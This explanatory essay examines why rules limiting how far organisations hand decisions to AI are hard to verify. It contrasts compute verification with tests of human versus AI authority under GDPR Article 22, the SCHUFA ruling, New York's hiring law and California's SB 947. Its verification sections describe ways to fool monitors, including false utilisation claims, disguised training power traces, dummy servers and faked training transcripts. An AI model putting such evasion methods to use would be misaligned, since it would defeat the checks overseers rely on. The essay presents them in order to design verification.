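# Why limits on delegating decisions to AI are hard to verify with the methods used for chips and training runs

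## What it means to hand a decision to an AI system

Delegating a decision to an AI system means letting its output settle a matter that a person, or a body such as a court or a board, would otherwise have settled. A bank delegates when a program refuses a loan and no loan officer looks at the application. A hospital delegates much less when a program marks a suspicious patch on a scan and a radiologist then reads the scan and makes the diagnosis. Some writers on AI policy want rules that limit delegation, but to check compliance, an outsider has to find out whether a person or an AI system is making the decisions. Researchers have worked out in some detail how outsiders could check limits on building AI systems, which takes large quantities of specialised hardware. Limits on delegation are much harder to check because they concern how an organisation works.

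People can delegate decisions to an AI system to different degrees. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, use "directness of impact" for the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a human intervening. They connect it with principal-agent theory, the part of economics that studies how a principal gives an agent tasks without specifying how to do them, when the two have different information and incentives. In their example of a literature review, someone using a search engine types the queries, opens the papers and judges which ones matter. Someone using a more capable system names a topic and gets back a finished review. The system has decided which papers were relevant, though the user may never have thought of that as a decision to give away. By contrast, many factory robots work for long periods without an operator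 but affect only the product in front of them. Chan and colleagues also hold that people remain responsible however much a system does, much as an employer can be liable for careless hiring.

### Training, inference and deployment

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, programs that take in text and produce text. To make one, a developer passes a very large amount of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, until it predicts the text well. This computation is called a training run and is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single pieces of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1,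 a Chinese model from early 2025. Policy writers use "compute" for both this kind of computation and the chips that supply it.

Once a model is trained, anyone who has its parameters can run it to produce outputs, which is called inference. The model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, though a company with many customers may produce answers around the clock. Deployment means putting a trained model to use, whether among the developer's own staff or outside.

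Organizations hand decisions to an AI system during deployment. A ministry or an insurer can start using a model long after its training run has ended, and can let the model's output decide more and more questions without any new training.

### The argument from competition

Much of the case for limiting delegation to AI, even when the systems work, rests on an argument about competition. In *Position*, the conference version of their essay "Gradual Disempowerment", Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) contrast the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful system abruptly seizes control, with a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. They think economies and governments have served people tolerably well because these institutions needed people. A state that depends on taxes on wages has a reason to look after wage-earners, but that reason would be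 much weaker if it depended on taxes on AI profits.

Once AI can do a job better or more cheaply, managers and officials come under pressure to take humans out of it, and those who resist lose ground to those who do not. If one insurer employs people to decide claims and its rival leaves them to a model, the first has to charge more or settle more slowly, and it may lose its customers whatever they think about AI. Kulveit and colleagues add that these pressures spread from one part of society to another. Voters might want the state to protect human jobs and judgement, but the companies that gain from replacing people also gain the money to influence the law and public opinion.

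All of these steps can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. "Alignment" means getting AI systems to do what their designers or users intend. On this argument, aligning each system is not enough, because every insurer's model could do exactly what that insurer wants while the industry as a whole moves in a direction its customers and staff would not have chosen. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, thinks that giving everyone a personal, well-aligned AI to look after their interests would help only at the margin, partly because individuals share the world with states and corporations that pursue their own goals.

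*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post whose author describes it as very rough notes, disputes this argument. It grants that ordinary citizens could lose influence but finds it hard to see how the people at the top would. It points out that there are only a few leading AI companies and states, that governments can regulate companies, and that leaders with truthful AI advisers would learn they were going to lose power in time to act. It also says that coordination among so few, who deal with each other repeatedly, "isn't too hard". The author thinks a likelier bad outcome is that a small group of people gains extreme power. The post also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent and an aligned system might choose better on their behalf.

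How well the reply works depends on the decision. It fits nuclear weapons well, since nine states have them, but it fits insurance badly, because there are thousands of insurers and no small group of leaders who could meet. The forum author comes close to admitting this when trying to build the strongest opposing case, which involves around twenty frontier AI companies, several rival blocs of states, hundreds of firms that adapt models for particular markets, and customers who come to prefer an AI that does not tell them what they are losing. The author found that case more convincing than expected. Other critics doubt the premises. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of several gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress.

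There is little direct evidence on how strong the competitive pressure is, but there is some expert opinion. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks in late 2025, over three rounds in which the experts could see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. They rated "competitive dynamics" among the five most severe risks. On average, they estimated a 16.6% chance that such competition would lead to catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are, where catastrophe means something like more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With what the study calls pragmatic mitigations, that estimate fell to 10% or less, while five other risks stayed above 10%, so these experts apparently think rules and restraint can reduce the risk. But the study's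 definition covers races between developers and states to build and release AI quickly. Insurers removing people from claims offices are at most a side effect of those races.

### Agreements, and the need to check them

If competition drives delegation, a rule that binds all the competitors could slow it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this point about the development of advanced AI, and it also applies to delegation. When breaking an agreement is worse for a party than keeping it, caution becomes an advantage instead of a handicap. An insurer that keeps human decision-makers would no longer lose business to one that had dismissed them, because the other insurer would be paying a penalty.

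A penalty works only if someone notices the breach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that states might cooperate only if they can check each other's compliance, and says such checks would have the same benefits for domestic regulation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines a verification mechanism as a process or tool that makes one party more confident that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. The party claiming to comply is the prover, and the party checking the claim is the verifier. They may be rival states, or a company and its regulator. The prover may cheat, and the second paper assumes that states might spend billions of dollars to get around the checks.

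A verifier needs something to observe that changes when the prover cheats, and a limit on training gives it one. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to stop the development of AI far beyond human ability, propose an agreement led by the United States and China. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1's training used about four times the upper limit. Scher and colleagues think the rule is practical to check because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which verifiers can find and monitor.

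They are more cautious about the use of finished models. Their framework focuses on training, and they warn that controls on inference "would require more invasive measures". That is one reason they want to halt before anyone has trained a system that is dangerous merely to run. A limit on delegation cannot avoid the problem this way, because the systems it applies to are already in use.

### Three sample rules

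Rules on delegation could take many forms. The following three are illustrations, worded for the purpose and not taken from any treaty or statute.

- The benefits rule: a public agency may not refuse, cut or stop a person's benefit on the output of an AI system alone. A human official has to make that decision.
- The launch rule: only a human being may order the launch of a nuclear weapon. AI systems may help with warning and analysis.
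- The research ceiling: a developer may let AI systems lead no more than a fixed share of its AI research, say a quarter.

The benefits rule protects claimants, who may want someone to hear their case and answer for the result. It would apply to a very large number of small decisions in many offices. The launch rule concerns a single act that everyone hopes will never happen, inside some of the world's most secretive organisations.

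The research ceiling has a different purpose, which is to guard against a feedback loop. AI systems that do AI research could produce better systems, which would do the research faster still, and some forecasters expect such a loop to run its course in months or a few years. The proposal by Scher and colleagues is a near precedent. It restricts certain AI research outright and aims to stop progress before AI can automate the field, partly because better algorithms undo limits on hardware. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. But their restriction covers the research whether people or AI systems do it. A ceiling of a quarter would leave the research legal and limit only how much of it AI could lead, so a verifier would have to distinguish two laboratories that run the same experiments on the same chips,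 one led by people and the other by AI.

### The claims office

For example, an insurer's claims office might handle 10,000 files a day. Each file contains a claim form, the customer's policy and supporting papers such as a repair estimate or a doctor's letter. The insurer must pay each claim in full, pay part of it or refuse it. The office uses a language model and could organise the work in three ways.

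In arrangement A, the AI condenses each file to a page. A staff member reads the page, opens the full file if something seems odd, and chooses the outcome.

In arrangement B, the AI proposes an outcome, gives reasons and drafts the letter to the customer. A member of staff can change any of it before signing.

In arrangement C, the AI decides. Its output goes straight to the payment system and the outgoing post, and staff look at a file only if the customer appeals.

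The same levels of delegation exist in military and scientific work. A model might summarise radar data for a commander, recommend a launch that the commander confirms, or give the launch order itself. In a laboratory, it might summarise the literature, propose experiments for a scientist to approve, or run the whole research programme and report at the end.

If the benefits rule also applied to private insurers, arrangement C would break it with every refusal, while arrangement A would seem to comply. Arrangement B is harder to judge, because the member of staff who signs has formal authority (the recognised right to decide) but may not have real authority (effective control over what the office decides). The insurer also has a motive to obscure which arrangement it uses, since C is likely to be the cheapest, and a customer could not tell from a refusal letter which arrangement produced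 it.

Like the customer, the regulator is not in the office and has to rely on what an outsider can obtain. The proposals for checking AI agreements include chip counts, records of how many tokens a customer uses, signed reports from the hardware about what it is running, and visits to the data centre. In all three arrangements, the same model processes the same 10,000 files a day. Which of these instruments could tell A, B and C apart?

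## How chips and training runs are verified

Researchers designed most of those instruments to find out whether somebody has secretly trained a large AI model. Seeing how the instruments do that makes it easier to judge what they could show about a claims office.

Much of the work builds on a proposal in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which draws on nuclear inspection. International inspectors check how states use centrifuges because the same kind of centrifuge can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. Similarly, the same AI chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. Shavit assumes that a chip owner might want to break the rules, but only if it could still look compliant. The verifier therefore doesn't have to make cheating impossible, as long as it would probably catch it.

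In outline, the verifier registers the chips, confirms their locations, and has the owners declare how they use the chips. It then checks that the declared work accounts for everything the chips could have done, and repeats parts of the declared training to see whether the declarations are true.

### Registering and locating the chips

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND and his co-authors explain why chips are better to track than electricity or algorithms. Electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms take up almost no space, so searching for either would intrude far more on uninvolved people.

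In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories that could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, so inspectors or cameras could watch those production lines and record every chip. Other firms then cut, package and ship the chips, and whoever last held a chip would be responsible if it disappeared. A shared directory would list each chip's identity number and owner, and owners would update it whenever they sold or scrapped a chip.

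Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how Nvidia's chips reach customers through server builders, a few large distributors and small resellers around the world. They don't think anyone could trace the paperwork for every chip, so they suggest checking a random sample. They also warn that sellers can forge documents.

The simplest way to confirm where chips are is to visit and check serial numbers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says in the *Summary* of its verification report that states could start doing this almost immediately. But inspectors can be fooled. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald write that the alleged scheme used dummy servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, in place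 of machines that had already left, and that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. They recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works.

Chips can also report their location remotely. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds puts the chip at most about 1,500 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald report a rudimentary prototype on Nvidia's H100 chip and say that Nvidia is developing its own version. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026. But the method only works after a chip is installed and online, and anyone who extracts the secret key can fake the location. MIRI notes that current chip security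 isn't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing that.

### Declaring the work

Baker and his co-authors want the owners of large clusters to declare which chips they have and what they use them for. Small-scale use would be exempt. The declaration of use would include model parameters, training data and code, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets.

To get around this, Shavit proposes that the owner first hand over only a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The hash changes if the file does. Later, the owner opens the real files inside a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides have secured and cut off from the outside world. The verifier runs its tests there and takes away little more than the result.

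Baker and his co-authors divide the verifier's task into four subgoals, which match four ways of cheating.

| Subgoal | What the verifier has to establish | How a prover could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The chips really did the declared work | Describe a training run falsely |
| 1B | The declared work obeys the rules | Declare a forbidden run and hope nobody notices |
| 2A | Known clusters did no other large-scale work | Run a secret job on declared chips |
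| 2B | No large clusters are hidden | Train at an undeclared site |

A verification regime is about as strong as its weakest subgoal, since a cheater needs to beat only one of these checks. For a cap on training, 1B is close to trivial because a verifier that trusts the declaration only has to compare the declared amount with the cap, whereas a rule about who makes decisions has no such number to compare.

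Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could cover all four subgoals if states built it fully. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Large AI projects have many potential informants. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues add that having so many potential informants could become less of a protection as AI takes over more of the engineering.

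### Accounting for the chips' capacity

To find secret jobs on declared chips, a verifier works out how much computation the chips could have done and subtracts what the owner has declared. The formula is:

FLOP = chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

The peak rate is the most operations a chip can perform per second, and utilisation is the share of that peak it achieves in practice. Avellar and Grunewald propose the same calculation for auditing how much compute cloud companies supply to each customer.

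A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 32,000 chips running for 90 days, assuming each chip has a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly that of an H100, and runs at 40% utilisation. Each chip would then do 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ over the roughly 7.8 million seconds in 90 days. In the same time, about 320 of these chips would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues proposed.

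An owner with 50,000 such chips could do about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If the declared jobs add up to 0.5 × 10²⁶, the remainder is large enough to hide the 10²⁶ run, and the owner would have to account for it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart describe the aim as showing that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

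This calculation is vulnerable to false claims about utilisation. An owner whose chips achieve 40% utilisation but who claims 20% can finish the declared work in half the time and use the other half for something else. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilisation as an open problem. To detect such false claims, they would look for declared jobs that run suspiciously slowly and chips that draw more power than those jobs need.

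Power measurements can help, at least in the laboratory. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He fitted a detector only to the permitted work (idling and inference), so it would flag anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

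That is impressive for a single chip running a small model, but one false alarm is too few to estimate a rate from. If the observed rate held for each of 32,000 chips, the verifier would get about 3,600 false alarms an hour. Kimpson also found that the monitor could miss hidden training without any warning sign if the operator had contaminated the original recordings of permitted work.

Measuring power for a whole data centre would need far fewer sensors. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, typically about once a second, so the power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. By looking for this rhythm, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, detected at least 96% of undisguised runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. Against the best disguise they tried, a day of monitoring still detected at least 87% of runs, and in small-scale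 tests the disguised runs needed about 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute for the same result. However, all the power traces were simulated, and the method detects a regular cycle, which other kinds of computing can also produce. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from heavy computing such as climate simulation.

### Checking a random sample

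No verifier could examine everything that every chip did, but random checks can be surprisingly powerful. Suppose a hidden run takes up a fraction f of all chip-time, and the verifier checks n moments of chip-time at random. Each check misses the run with probability 1 − f, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of catching it at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the hidden run takes 10% of chip-time, 44 checks find it with 99% probability, since 0.9⁴⁴ is just under 0.01. The number of checks needed depends on the hidden run's share of chip-time, not on the total number of chips. If that share falls to 1%, the verifier needs 459 checks for the same probability.

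This assumes that checking a chip used in a forbidden run always exposes the run, which Shavit's design tries to ensure. The chip's firmware (its built-in software) would save a copy of the model parameters in its memory at random moments and keep a hash of each copy. An inspector would confirm the serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the log of hashes. To avoid slowing the chips, Shavit suggests saving a copy about once every ten days. A chip used in a forbidden run for a month would then have a 5% chance of holding no trace of it. For a run on a tenth of the chips, that raises the number of checks needed from 44 to 47.

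Shavit estimates that the number of chip inspections needed falls sharply as training runs get larger. If an owner has 100,000 H100s and a verifier wants a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end, a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would require 771 inspections a year. A run the size of GPT-3's training, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, would require 24,300, because it could occupy a much smaller share of the chips. A run above 10²⁶ FLOP would require 60.

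Shavit also estimated that about 230 inspectors could monitor the whole world for training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That is fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The 10 million figure is probably low now, since Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023 alone. More chips would require more inspectors, but the total would still be modest by the standards of most regulators.

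### Repeating parts of the training

A hash in a chip's log shows only that the chip's memory held a particular set of numbers. To find out what the chip was doing, the verifier asks the owner for a training transcript: the data in the order it was used, the settings, and copies of the parameters saved during training. If the transcript is accurate, training on that data with those settings should produce the numbers hashed in the log.

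Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the verifier picks a few stretches of the run, each between two saved copies of the model. For each stretch, the verifier trains from the earlier copy on the declared data and checks whether the result is close to the later one. The match can't be required to be exact, because small hardware variations make otherwise identical runs diverge.

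The method adapts "proof of learning", which other researchers devised to let developers prove that a model was theirs. Attackers have since fooled the original version with fake transcripts. Shavit's version is harder to secure, because a government might be willing to spend more on a convincing fake than the original run cost. One defence is to make the owner commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it cannot yet know which numbers the chips will log. Shavit left a provably secure method to future research, and Baker and colleagues still listed detecting such fakes as an open problem in 2025.

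### What exists now

States and companies can already inspect sites, check serial numbers, install cameras and vet customers. Location checks are at the prototype stage. Some recent Nvidia chips can attest to the software they are running, though Baker and colleagues doubt that this would hold up against a determined state.

Most of the other methods are still being researched. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of development. Baker and colleagues think provers could probably get around all three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and that the layers that rely on people could be ready soonest. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a MIRI working paper, describes a system that operators could quickly fit to existing data centres, but it remains a proposal.

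The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, is more optimistic, listing both the amount of compute and its division between training and inference among the things verifiers can check today or in the near future. That seems fair for the amount, but checking the division depends on the kind of sensing that Kimpson tested on one chip and in simulation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that without such tools, an inspector standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing.

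### Why this can work for training, and what could undermine it

Compute has several properties that make the whole approach possible:

- It is physical. Chips take up space, use power, give off heat and have to travel from a factory to a building.
- Inspectors can count it. Chips have serial numbers, and simple multiplication converts chips and days into FLOP.
- It is concentrated. Few factories make the chips, and few organisations own them by the thousand.
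- It is necessary. Developers cannot currently train a leading model without a great deal of it.
- The rule sets a threshold in the same unit that the verifier measures. A run above the limit is a violation whatever the developer meant to do with the model.

Some of these properties could weaken. A state might put a data centre underground or underwater, where satellites would struggle to find it. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, but that does little about chips sold before tracking began. Shavit concedes that, because of these older chips, the system can't detect training runs below a certain size. By the formula above, 5,000 untracked H100-equivalent chips could do about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, some fifteen times the limit Scher and colleagues proposed. Other tools don't fill this gap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster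 I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, proposes recording all traffic in and out of a data centre but explicitly excludes hidden compute from its scope.

Distributed training, in which several sites work on one model together, makes the concentration of chips in large data centres less useful to verifiers. Verifiers would like to ignore small data centres, but Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run. They consider limits on the connections between groups of chips a promising remedy. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links and an external link that is fast enough to send text to users but too slow for the constant exchange of updates that training requires.

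Better algorithms may be the hardest problem, because they reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model. If that requirement falls to a third of its previous level each year, as estimated, a model that takes 32,000 chips for 90 days today would take about 1,200 chips for the same period in three years, even without better chips. A fixed limit would then allow more and more capable models, and lowering it would mean searching for smaller and smaller runs. Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to keep watch on the most advanced systems, so that governments can prepare defences before many others can build the same thing. They don't expect it to keep any particular capability out of reach forever.

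## When the same AI output is advice and when it is a decision

Suppose the insurer's model reads a claim for a flooded kitchen and writes that the company should refuse it because the policy excludes groundwater. In arrangement B, this sentence appears on a staff member's screen, and she can accept or change it. In arrangement C, the same sentence goes to the payment system, which closes the claim. The model does the same computation in both arrangements, but in B nothing happens to the customer until a person acts.

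Whether an AI output is advice or a decision depends on facts about the office that uses it, such as which software acts on the output and whether staff have time to read the file, so nobody can tell from the output alone. These facts can change while the model stays the same. If a staff member who reviews claims gradually stops reading the files and signs whatever the model recommends, the model is now deciding the claims, even though the software and the organisation chart haven't changed.

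### Formal and real authority

Economists have also studied this problem in human organisations. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how the person with the formal right to make a decision may not be the one who effectively makes it. Shareholders formally control a company's board, for example, but the board may follow the top executives, who in turn often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

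In their model, a superior and a subordinate have to choose one project from several that look alike at first. Each project would bring the superior some profit and the subordinate some private benefit, such as easier work or better career prospects. Both can investigate the projects. The superior has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability e. Each can raise their own probability by making more effort, which is a burden to them.

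The superior keeps the right to decide throughout. If she has learned what the projects are worth, she picks her favourite, which is worth B to her. If she has learned nothing and he is informed, he recommends his own favourite and she follows the recommendation, because a project chosen blindly might lose a lot of money. His favourite is worth αB to her on average. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that they both prefer the same project. Her expected payoff is therefore:

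EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of her investigation

The subordinate has real authority when he has a recommendation and his superior is uninformed. This happens with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that she is informed and e is the probability that he has a recommendation. If he always has one and she is informed about one project choice in ten, he effectively decides nine times out of ten, though she could have overruled him every time.

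The superior investigates until the extra effort outweighs the gain, which is proportional to (1 − αe)B. If her adviser always has a recommendation (e = 1) and shares her preference half the time (α = 0.5), being informed is worth half of B. If he shares it 98% of the time, being informed is worth only 2% of B, so she has less reason to check a better adviser. Aghion and Tirole also show that the subordinate gains real authority when the superior has too many people to supervise or when a decision is urgent.

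Much of this fits an AI adviser well. If fifty people handle the insurer's 10,000 files a day, each gets 200 and has less than two and a half minutes per file. The model has processed the whole file and the staff member hasn't, so accepting its proposal may be sensible. The AI can therefore end up with real authority even if she is neither lazy nor careless. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, applies the distinction to commercial language models and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still sign off.

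Arrangement C resembles what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without approval and the superior can step in afterwards at some loss. In their example, the superior reverses a project only when leaving it alone would lose more than stopping it. An insurer that reviews refusals only on appeal puts part of the burden of stepping in on the customer, who has to write in.

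Aghion and Tirole's model fits AI less well where it depends on the subordinate's motives. Their main reason for giving up formal authority is that a subordinate works harder if nobody can overrule him, but a language model produces its recommendation either way. If e is therefore fixed, the superior's payoff from handing over the formal right is eαB + (1 − e)EB, before the cost of investigating. Keeping the right is worth Ee(1 − α)B more, which is never negative but can be tiny. With B at 100, E at 0.1, α at 0.9 and an adviser that always has an answer (e = 1), the superior gets 91 by keeping the right and 90 by giving it up. By this reasoning, an organisation would keep the formal right to overrule its AI and seldom use it, at least if wages for the people who sign are low enough to ignore.

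It is also unclear whose preferences α should measure when the adviser is software. According to Park, they are partly the vendor's, because the company that trains a commercial model limits what it will recommend, and the customer can adjust its instructions only within those limits. Park calls this "stacked delegation". In tests on 20 invented management choices, a version of Meta's Llama model with alignment training was much less able than the version without it to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it good reason to. Leading commercial models were about as rigid as the version with alignment training, or more so. Some of the real authority in a claims office may therefore belong to the vendor.

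In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who knows nothing prefers to admit it. A language model can misread a file and still confidently recommend a refusal, so the superior can't treat a recommendation as evidence that the AI was informed.

Aghion and Tirole admit that real authority is hard to measure. They suggest using questionnaires, counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, and checking who benefits from decisions and whose favour people in the organisation seek. They also suggest looking at how courts assess authority, for instance when deciding who is liable for damage. Legislators and judges have since had to decide how much reliance on a computer's output makes that output a decision.

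### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

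The "solely" condition looks easy to avoid, since a company can put a person at the end of the process. The leading case on this concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it told her the score and the general method but called the detailed weighting a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders made the actual decisions.

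The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into or end a contract. The judges were worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to the applicant, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to explain it.

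The test therefore depends on what banks do with the score. The German court that referred the case had found that when a consumer applies for a loan, an insufficient score leads the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site about constitutional law, points out that the score counted as a decision because of this finding. The same score might not have been a decision if the lender had often ignored it. The ruling set no percentage for "strongly".

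To satisfy the test, a claimant or regulator would need records of scores and outcomes for many applicants. The lenders know the outcomes, the agency knows how it calculated the scores, and the applicant knows little more than that they were refused. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply, which helps a regulator that asks. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a violation doesn't depend on an individual invoking it. But a regulator still has to know which cases to investigate. Even in OQ's case, the ruling did not settle whether the scoring was lawful. The National Law Review reported that the German court still had to determine whether national law contained a valid exception.

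### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates software that employers use to screen job candidates and decide on promotions. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers may use such a tool only if it has undergone a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received notice. An employer that meets those conditions may therefore delegate the decision completely.

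In New York City's AI rule, the definition of a covered tool sets how much a decision must depend on AI for the rule to apply, as "solely" does in the GDPR. According to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*, the tool must issue a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Read naturally, "substantially assist" could include a ranking that a recruiter consults and often follows.

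NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrowed the phrase to three cases. In the first, an employer relies solely on the output, "with no other factors considered", as the National Law Review quoted it. In the second, the employer uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other. In the third, the employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. A recruiter who gives an AI score the same weight as an interview is outside all three cases. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) noted that employers therefore appear free to use a tool without a bias audit if they use its output in other ways.

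Knowing how much weight the employer gives the score would settle the matter. That weight may be written down if a formula combines several scores, but a recruiter who glances at a ranking and reads some CVs records no weights. Either way, the employer holds whatever evidence exists and is the first to judge whether the law applies. If it decides the law doesn't apply, it publishes nothing, and an outsider can't tell whether it is exempt or breaking the law.

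In December 2025, an audit by the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the city department enforcing the law had trouble finding non-compliance when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits, and that applicants were often unaware that such tools were screening them. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the department had found one. The sample is small and the violations are only potential, so the figures don't give a citywide rate, but they suggest that the department missed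 most of the violations a second review could find.

### California's law on firing

California's governor signed a more direct rule, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, effective 1 July 2027. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer "shall not rely solely" on an automated decision system when disciplining or firing an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person can't do so, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer must also tell the employee in writing about its primary reliance on the system and the human review.

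The legislature defined neither "solely" nor "primarily". It listed what the reviewer may use for corroboration, including personnel files, the employee's work and witness interviews, but the reviewer may instead use the data that produced the output. Suppose a system recommends firing a warehouse worker because her scanner recorded too few parcels. A manager could open the scanner data, see the low number and corroborate the decision without finding out that the scanner was broken. In June, the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) described an earlier version of the bill that required the reviewer to investigate independently, but the final text has no such requirement.

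The law has long required procedures where nobody can measure influence. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) describes how American courts review the decisions of expert agencies. Judges who can't tell whether a technical decision was correct can still check whether the agency gave reasons and considered the whole record. In the same way, a Californian employer could show that a reviewer opened certain files and wrote down what they contained. That would be evidence that the review happened, but weak evidence of whether the reviewer would ever have disagreed.

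The employer holds nearly all of this evidence, as in New York, but SB 947 changes who has to produce it. Once someone has shown that an employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the required steps. This helps enforcers, who no longer have to prove what a manager was thinking. But the clause that shifts the burden applies to "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the main rule covers discipline and termination. "Deactivation" seems to be left over from earlier drafts, and an employer might argue that the burden does not shift when it fires someone.

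An employee who suspects the use of AI still has to make that first showing. The notice would help, but only employers that admit they relied primarily on AI have to send one. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which might have little effect on a large company, although prosecutors and the state's Labor Commissioner can also seek punitive damages in court.

### The claims office under the three tests

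The New York and California laws apply only to employment, but their wording can be borrowed for the insurer's three arrangements.

| Test | A: the AI summarises | B: the AI proposes | C: the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: does the refusal draw strongly on the output? | Probably not, since a summary proposes no outcome | Yes, if staff accept proposed refusals in almost all cases | Yes |
| New York: is the output the only, heaviest or overriding factor? | Probably not, since a page of prose is hardly a score or ranking | Only if the proposal outweighs everything else in the file | Yes |
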